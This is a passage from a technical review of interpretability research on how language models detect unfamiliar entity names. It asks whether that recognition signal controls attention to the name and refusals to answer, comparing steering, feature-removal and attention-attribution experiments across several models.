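"I" is on the added side of both directions and "The" on the subtracted side of both, which raises the cosine. "It" is on opposite sides, which lowers it. For a rough estimate, suppose all rows have length 1 and the rows of different words are perpendicular. Each shared word then contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product, so the total is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05. The lengths of the two directions are √(10/25) = 0.63 and √(8/16) = 0.71, which gives

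cos = 0.05 / (0.63 × 0.71) ≈ 0.11

The shared words could therefore account for nearly all of the measured 0.12, although real rows are not exactly perpendicular. The shared words may also explain why the cosine was similar, between 0.12 and 0.20, in all four chat models tested, since Galeone and colleagues used the same word lists for each model.

The cosine was also almost identical in Gemma's base version (0.1197) and chat version (0.1200). The paper presents this as evidence that the gap between detection and control arises before chat training. But the calculation uses only the output weights, so it can't show how either version processes an unfamiliar name.

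In the base model, activations for real entities lay 23.2 units further towards the cautious words than those for invented entities, but in the chat model, activations for invented entities lay 49.8 units further towards them than those for real ones. Chat training seems to have made invented names shift the activations towards a cautious opening, even though many replies still contained invented facts.

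### Late edits and invented-looking names

Another limitation is where the experiments measured and changed the signal. Galeone and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, which also reflect the question and the reply the model is about to begin. They added the word-based direction in the last six of Gemma's 26 layers.

The SAE feature is also late in the model, at layer 22. In the same model, the unknown-entity latent that strongly raises refusals is in layer 15, and the main heads that read facts from names are in layers 18 and 20. Amplifying a feature in layer 22 can't affect those heads, and few layers remain that could turn it into a refusal. The feature's failure is therefore compatible with the earlier latent's strong effect.

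Many of the names look invented, so the detection direction may partly represent unusual spelling as well as unfamiliarity. If the model refuses because it lacks facts, making a name seem more oddly spelled won't necessarily cause a refusal. Real but obscure names would make a better test.

### The 15° rotation

Galeone and colleagues then tried to close the gap by turning the detection direction towards the refusal direction:

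d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_perp

Here d_perp is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d_detect, rescaled to length 1. At 15°, the new direction is 0.97 times d_detect plus 0.26 times d_perp.

On 20 questions about invented entities, the model refused 12 without steering. It refused 17 with the unrotated direction, 18 after a rotation of 15° and 16 after a rotation of 90°. These differences are too small to favour any angle. A larger test used 115 new questions:

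| Questions | Without steering | With the 15° direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Less obvious inventions, such as a fictional treaty (30) | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real entities (55) | None wrongly refused | One wrongly refused |

Steering made the model refuse many more questions about invented things, with little loss on real ones. But this test did not include the unrotated direction, which had done almost as well on the smaller set, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the rotation.

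### Removing 200 features from a larger model

Vicentino tested whether the recognition signal in Qwen3.6-27B could also control refusals. The aim was to make the model better at refusing when it lacks an answer and replying when it has one. Steering with a single feature had no effect on this calibration.

A single feature may carry too little of the signal to control refusal. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features linked to the assistant's personas, reports that removing one feature rarely changed the associated behaviour, and notes that other features may carry the same information. That finding concerns removal, however, and redundancy is a less natural explanation when adding a feature has no effect.

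Vicentino therefore removed 200 features at once, 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing random sets of 200. This looked like a success until a model judge checked whether the answers were right:

| Replies about known entities | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 62% | 77% |
| Right answer | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

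The removal made the model answer slightly more often and never correctly. Vicentino concludes that it induces hallucinations instead of improving calibration.

This result is hard to apply to the gate hypothesis because baseline accuracy was so low. The model answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly, so these entities are not known in the usual sense, and accuracy could fall by at most 8 percentage points. The random control is also fairly weak, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt. Random features that are equally active on these questions would be a stricter comparison.

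A simple gate also doesn't easily explain the direction of the change. Removing the 200 features raised the share of replies that gave an answer from 70% to 77%. If the features mostly marked known entities, removing them should have led to more refusals. If they mostly marked unknown entities, they should have been nearly inactive on these questions, and removing them should have done little. The features probably do more than mark familiarity.

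### Jordan's familiarity or Jordan's facts

Boosting features can also supply an answer, which can look like controlling a recognition signal. In the small forum experiment on Gemma 2 2B, boosting 4,697 Jordan features made "basketball" the top guess for Batkin, evidently because those features carried some of Jordan's facts.

This follows from the selection rule, because a feature that is active for Jordan but not for Batkin could represent fame, basketball, Chicago or the surname itself. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues produced this kind of effect on purpose, using groups of features they had identified for concepts such as countries and for relations such as "capital city". Amplifying these groups made the model give counterfactual answers, and combining a concept with a relation changed both parts of the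 answer. Groups of features, unlike a gate, can therefore carry the content of an answer.

The 106 features active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, but for none of the unknown names, are a better candidate for a familiarity signal. Removing them lowered the probability of "basketball" less than removing random features did, but the random sets were about five times as large. If the effects add up, each shared feature accounts for a drop of 0.017%, slightly more than the 0.013% for each random one. The comparison doesn't show whether the model has a recognition circuit.

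Adding features from a famous tennis player to the Batkin prompt would help separate familiarity from facts. If the added features carry facts, "tennis" should become more likely. If they carry only familiarity, whichever sport was already most likely for Batkin should become even more likely.

### Training a model to act on the signal

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, were much more successful at turning a detection signal into refusals. Their method, Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning, trains the effect of steering into the model's weights. They first asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B each question ten times, and counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong.

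They then took the residual stream a at the last token of each question, in layer 16 of 32, and calculated the average for known questions, ā_k, and for unknown ones, ā_u. These averages set a target for each question:

target for an unknown question = a + 4(ā_u − ā_k)

target for a known question = a + 4(ā_k − ā_u)

The two groups move in opposite directions, each by four times the original gap between their averages, which would make that gap nine times as large. Finally, the researchers trained part of one layer to produce activations close to these targets, so the model needs no steering when it answers questions.

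They tested the method on three sets of factual questions, including EntityQA, which covers players, films, cities and songs:

| Training questions | Test questions | Hallucinations on unknown questions | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, one group | PopQA, another group | 74.4% → 23.4% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| TriviaQA, from Wikipedia | TriviaQA, from the web | 50.7% → 32.4% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
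| TriviaQA | EntityQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 95.8% |

The starting figures for EntityQA may be unreliable, because they match those for the TriviaQA web questions to two decimal places and another table from Yang and colleagues gives a starting accuracy of 88.6% on EntityQA. The drop to 11.7% may therefore be larger or smaller than it appears.

The scoring again relies on matching refusal phrases, which biases it towards counting replies as refusals. When the trained model answered a question about the song "I Wanna Be A Hippy" ten times, three replies expressed ignorance but also named an artist.

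Yang and colleagues chose layer 16 because steering there reduced hallucinations while preserving correct answers, so they selected it for control as well as detection. Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector for every question, reduced hallucinations about as well, but accuracy on known questions fell from about 90% to about 10% when they steered in layer 30. Their trained layer does better because it learns to shift known and unknown questions in opposite directions, in effect adding a new connection between detection and refusal.

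This success is good evidence that a model can learn to act on such a signal, but not that the original model already did. Before training, the model invented answers to at least half of the unknown questions in two of the question sets, even though its activations already distinguished unknown questions from known ones. Other training methods can produce similar refusals without a steering vector. Reinforcement learning, for example, reduced hallucinations on EntityQA to 12.8%, though accuracy on known questions dropped to 85.2%.

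The direction also differs from recognition of a name. Yang and colleagues labelled whole questions and read the activations after each question ended, so the direction may represent whether the model can answer the question. If so, it could in principle separate a question about Jordan's sport from an obscure one about his childhood.

### Directions that turn confabulation on and off

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, controlled a model's behavior without retraining it. Confabulation here means inventing facts about an unknown entity. They asked the chat version of Llama 3 8B about known and invented entities in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and medical conditions. They read the activations at the last prompt token in layer 14 of 32 and simplified them with sparse principal component analysis, which keeps a few directions of large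 variation and sets many of their entries to zero. They used the difference between the simplified averages for known and invented entities as a steering direction.

Adding the celebrity direction to questions from the other categories steadily reduced confabulation as the steering grew stronger in one direction. Moderate steering left the model's answers about known entities largely unaffected, but extreme steering made them worse. In one example, the unsteered model listed the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist, while the steered model said there was no such disorder.

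The direction seems to depend on more than the name. Ardoin and colleagues fitted a classifier to requests for short celebrity biographies, and it distinguished known from invented entities in the other categories with 94.2% accuracy. When they fitted it to questions about the last letter of the same names, accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than chance. They infer that the direction captures how the model responds to a request for facts as well as whether it knows the name.

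That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The method for simplifying the activations does not use the labels, so it may discard a familiarity signal that varies less than something else in the prompt. The medical questions do ask for facts, and a classifier fitted to them also reached only 51.2% on other categories.

Steering also changed confabulation in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads. Evidently, a direction can influence whether a model confabulates or declines to answer, without changing how strongly any head attends to a name.

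### What could reconcile the results

Some of the suspected flaws in the Gemma study can't fully explain its failures, because Ardoin and colleagues also used invented entities and read the activations at the last prompt token. The choice of layer is a more promising explanation:

| Direction or feature | Groups compared | Layer changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B | Known and unknown names | 15 of 26 | Many more refusals |
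| Ardoin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Known and invented entities | 14 of 32 | Less confabulation |
| Galeone and colleagues' SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | Real and invented entities | 22 of 26 | None |
| Kazei, Qwen3-1.7B | Refusals and wrong answers | Last layers | Many more replies that open like refusals |

Familiarity directions worked in the middle layers, but in the last layers the direction that worked was one Kazei had fitted to the model's own refusals. We would expect this pattern if the middle layers detect an unfamiliar name and later layers turn that signal into a refusal. The pattern also fits the effects Che and Li found at natural values with an average-difference direction in layer 15 of Gemma.

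Kazei's results also make the 83° angle weaker evidence that detecting an unfamiliar name doesn't control refusal. Kazei found three refusal directions in Qwen, using a probe, an SAE feature and direct optimisation, and they were 50° to 81° apart. Adding a vector along any of them, no longer than the hidden state itself, turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals. Two directions can therefore be almost perpendicular and still have similar effects on refusal.

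The layer explanation does not account for all the results. Vicentino's best latent was in the middle of the network, yet steering with a single feature there had no effect. Removing 500 neurons in layer 15 of Gemma also had no effect. Both interventions may have altered too little of a signal spread over many features, but neither experiment establishes this. The models and their training also differ, so a familiarity signal may influence refusals more in some models than in others.

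Researchers could test this by using real names to fit two directions at every layer of the same model, one separating known from unknown names and the other separating refusals from invented answers about equally unfamiliar names. They would then add each direction at a strength matched to the natural difference between the groups it separates, and have a judge read the full replies. If later layers convert familiarity into refusal, adding the familiarity direction should change refusals in the middle layers and lose its effect towards the end, while the refusal direction should keep its effect. If the familiarity direction has no effect at any layer, the model detects unfamiliar names without using that direction to decide whether to refuse.

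## Whether one signal drives both attention and refusal

In the gate hypothesis, one recognition signal both raises attention to a name and suppresses refusal, but researchers have studied these effects in different models and tasks. The evidence on attention comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 completing sentences, while the evidence that recognition inhibits a default refusal comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku answering as an assistant.

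Ferrando and colleagues come closest to connecting attention and refusal, because they steered both with the same latents. But they measured attention on unfinished sentences and refusals on questions to the chat model, and they did not report where the chat model attended while it was refusing. Che and Li recorded refusals and accuracy but not attention. No published experiment appears to change a recognition signal and measure both attention and refusal in the same run.

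Brzezinka measured attention and refusal in the same four Polish models, without changing either. Attention was measured by its entropy, −Σ A(r, c) log A(r, c), which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. In each model's best layer, entropy separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of 0.84–0.99. Yet only two of the models' 2,520 answers about athletes were refusals, though two thirds of the answers were about obscure or fabricated athletes. The prompt's request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times for 24 of the 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

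The Polish models' attention therefore varies with familiarity even though they almost never refuse. This is only indirect evidence about the heads that retrieve facts, because entropy does not show whether a head attends to the name.

### Three possible arrangements

Attention and refusal could be connected in at least three ways:

- Shared signal: recognition raises attention to the name and, by another route, suppresses refusal.
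- Missing fact: recognition affects only attention. When attention is weak, the fact does not reach the end of the prompt, and the model refuses because it has no answer.
- Separate signals: one signal sets attention and another suppresses refusal. They occur together because well-known names tend to have both.

In normal operation, all three arrangements produce "Basketball" for Michael Jordan and an apology for Michael Batkin. Interventions can distinguish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention head gives the name a weight of 0.7 when the recognition signal is on and 0.3 when it is off. Jordan's sport is stored at his name with a strength of 10, and Batkin's with a strength of 0. The amount of the fact that reaches the end of the prompt is the weight times the strength, which is 7 for Jordan and 0 for Batkin. In the missing-fact arrangement, the model refuses if this amount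 is below 5. In the shared-signal arrangement, it refuses if the signal is off.

If there are separate signals, the result depends on which one the experimenter has found:

| Intervention | Shared signal | Missing fact | Separate: attention signal changed | Separate: refusal signal changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan: signal off | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Jordan: signal off, attention held at 0.7 | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
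| Jordan: signal left on, attention set to 0.3 | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Batkin: signal on | Invents a sport | Refuses | Refuses | Invents a sport |

An experimenter can distinguish a shared signal from a missing fact by changing the signal while holding attention fixed, or by changing attention alone. But a shared signal and a separate refusal signal produce the same replies in every row, so the experimenter also has to record attention to tell them apart. Turning off a shared signal lowers the attention weight on "Jordan" from 0.7 to 0.3, while turning off a separate refusal signal doesn't change it.

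A real model may combine these arrangements. Suppose turning the signal off adds 40 refusals per 100 questions normally, but only 30 when attention is held fixed. If the effects of the two routes add up, about a quarter of the total effect passes through attention.

The intervention should change only the attribute extraction heads. The recognition signal at the name also reaches the end of the prompt through attention, so lowering every head's attention to "Jordan" would reduce how much of that signal arrives. The model might then refuse even in the shared-signal arrangement.

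### Why attribution graphs cannot decide

The 2025 attribution graphs hold every attention weight at its value from the original run, so they omit any effect a feature has by changing attention. In the invented example, the basketball information at "Jordan" contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the answer. Without the recognition signal it would contribute 3, so 4 of the 7 units depend on recognition. The graph would still attribute all 7 to the basketball information and none to the recognition signal.

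Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their graphs. The model correctly completed the acronym of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. They suggest that the word acts mainly by changing attention.

The graphs for Jordan and Batkin also don't show why a head attends to the name. In the Jordan graph, features for Michael Jordan activate known-answer features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. If the known-answer features act at the end of the prompt, a head must carry the information there from the name. That head may have attended to "Jordan" because the name was familiar or because the question about sport matched what the model had stored about him. The inhibition could therefore come from a signal that also drives attention, or from facts that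 strong attention had already retrieved.

Later graphs can have the same limitation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the open-source tool circuit-tracer, also freezes the attention patterns.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method called QK attribution to fill this gap. The letters stand for query and key. An attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that attends and the one that receives attention. An SAE can express each as a sum of feature directions d_i with activations a_i, a constant bias and an error that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out the two sums gives

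score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j s_ij + terms involving the biases and errors

s_ij = (d_i W_Q) · (d_j W_K) / √d

Here i indexes features at the attending position, and j indexes features at the position it attends to, whose activations are a′_j. W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same sum and points out that s_ij depends only on the model's weights. The activations on a given prompt then determine how much each pair adds to the score.

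Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Jordan" has a known-entity feature with activation 3 and a basketball feature with activation 4. At the end of the prompt, one feature represents a question about sport (activation 2) and another the start of a reply (activation 1):

| Feature at the end of the prompt | With known-entity feature | With basketball feature |
|---|---|---|
| Question about sport | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 2 × 4 × 0.3 = 2.4 |
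| Start of a reply | 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 × 4 × 0 = 0 |

The score is 4.2, with 1.8 from the known-entity feature and 2.4 from the basketball feature. If the exponentials of the other tokens' scores add up to 20, the attention weight on "Jordan" is e^4.2 / (e^4.2 + 20) = 0.77. The weight would be 0.36 without the known-entity feature, 0.23 without the basketball feature, and 0.05 with neither, as for Batkin. Real attributions would show how much of the gap in attention between Jordan and Batkin comes from recognition and how much from stored facts that match the question.

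The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on competition between tokens. The weight on "Jordan" can fall because another token's score rises, even if every term in the table stays the same. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand. The number of terms is also a problem, because 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs.

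*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead splits the query into a few low-dimensional parts and calculates how much of the attention score each explains. Some of the score remains unexplained, and when the parts overlap, their shares depend on the order in which the researcher removes the parts. Name recognition and stored facts probably overlap in this way, so the share due to recognition could be ambiguous.

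### Demonstrations on other tasks

The clearest published parallel to an entity-recognition gate comes from an experiment with a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. An ordinary attribution graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to the letter "B", but not why it attended to that letter.

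QK attribution revealed the missing step. Features on the tokens of option B mark it as the correct answer. In a small group of heads, these features interact with features at the end of the prompt that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. This interaction raises attention to option B, and the heads copy its letter. To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and, in further runs, strengthened them on A or C. They report that Haiku's answer changed in ways that support the mechanism.

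The "correct answer" features influence which letter the heads copy without representing a letter themselves. A known-entity feature could affect attention to "Jordan" in the same way.

Another experiment shows how to change attention alone. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues removed features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the first "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to edit about 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze attention in the other heads. They attribute this to later heads, which otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. An experiment on "Jordan" could likewise miss a real effect if the other heads could compensate.

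Attention can affect a judgement as well as supply a fact. When the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found attention heads that check whether the colour fits the fruit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed where the heads attended and turned the reply from "Yes" to "No". A refusal could in principle depend on attention similarly, as the missing-fact arrangement requires.

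### Known and unknown names

No published study appears to have used QK attribution to compare known and unknown names. The examples in Kamath and colleagues cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and true or false statements. But in a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads generally tended to attend to names, regardless of the features at the end of the prompt. An unfamiliar name might therefore attract some attention just because it is a name.

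In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens, and use it to study four attention heads. They returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. The head seems to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant. Features that mark content in different ways are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but become similar after multiplication by the head's key matrix, so the head treats them alike. The same analysis of the extraction heads in Gemma 2 would show whether they treat the known-entity direction as a mark of relevance.

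Another of the four heads responds to how two things are related, so attention to a name need not reflect familiarity. In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which he is better known. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities from one country and one from another, it attended from the first country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Some of the difference in attention between Jordan and Batkin could likewise depend on how well the name matches the question.

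One prompt about Jordan would also be too little evidence. Individual attributions suggested that a third head links the two tokens into which the model splits any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Weighing the arrangements

Interventions that make unknown names look familiar are the best evidence against a pure missing-fact arrangement. If refusal depended only on a missing fact, these interventions should have little effect, because there is still no fact to retrieve. Yet strong steering of the known-answer features made Haiku name a sport for Batkin. In Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li removed more than half of the extra refusals by giving unknown names the average-difference component of known ones, at natural values. However, the model might still retrieve a plausible guess and treat it as an answer,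 which a modified missing-fact arrangement would allow.

Llama 3.1 8B fits the missing-fact arrangement better. In the same tests, making known names look unfamiliar produced most of the extra refusals, while making unknown names look familiar prevented few. We would expect this if a signal of unfamiliarity stops the model from retrieving Jordan's sport, but a signal of familiarity cannot supply a sport for Batkin. Several redundant signals of unfamiliarity could also produce this pattern.

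Nguyen and colleagues found some indirect evidence linking refusal to a missing answer. When they amplified the components that favour an answer by a factor of ten, unnecessary refusals nearly disappeared. The models still gave most of their unsupported answers even when the components that favour admitting ignorance were amplified by a factor of a thousand. Whether these models refuse may therefore depend more on how strongly an answer has formed than on a separate refusal signal. However, the experiments scaled the components' outputs rather than attention to names.

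The evidence for separate signals is that the two effects don't always occur together. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the unknown-entity latent increased refusals, but the top latent barely lowered attention. In Llama, the known-entity latent raised attention without reducing refusals. These comparisons are rough because the refusal experiments also edited tokens after the name. Attention was also averaged over all later heads, so a small average change could hide a large change in the few heads that retrieve the fact.

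One signal could plausibly drive both attention and refusal in Gemma 2 2B, where the same unknown-entity latent lowers attention and raises refusals under strong steering. But at the values it naturally takes, that latent has little effect on refusals. The average-difference direction has a larger effect on refusals, but nobody has measured its effect on attention. This direction may also combine two signals, one that affects attention and another that affects refusal.

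Llama may be the best model for a direct test because its average-difference direction has such a large effect. An experimenter could repeat the intervention that makes known names look unfamiliar, this time holding the extraction heads' attention at its original values. If most of the added refusals remained, the direction would be affecting refusal by a route other than those heads' attention. If they disappeared, weaker attention would be causing them. The experimenter could also measure how far attention falls when it isn't held fixed, which would show whether the same direction drives both effects.
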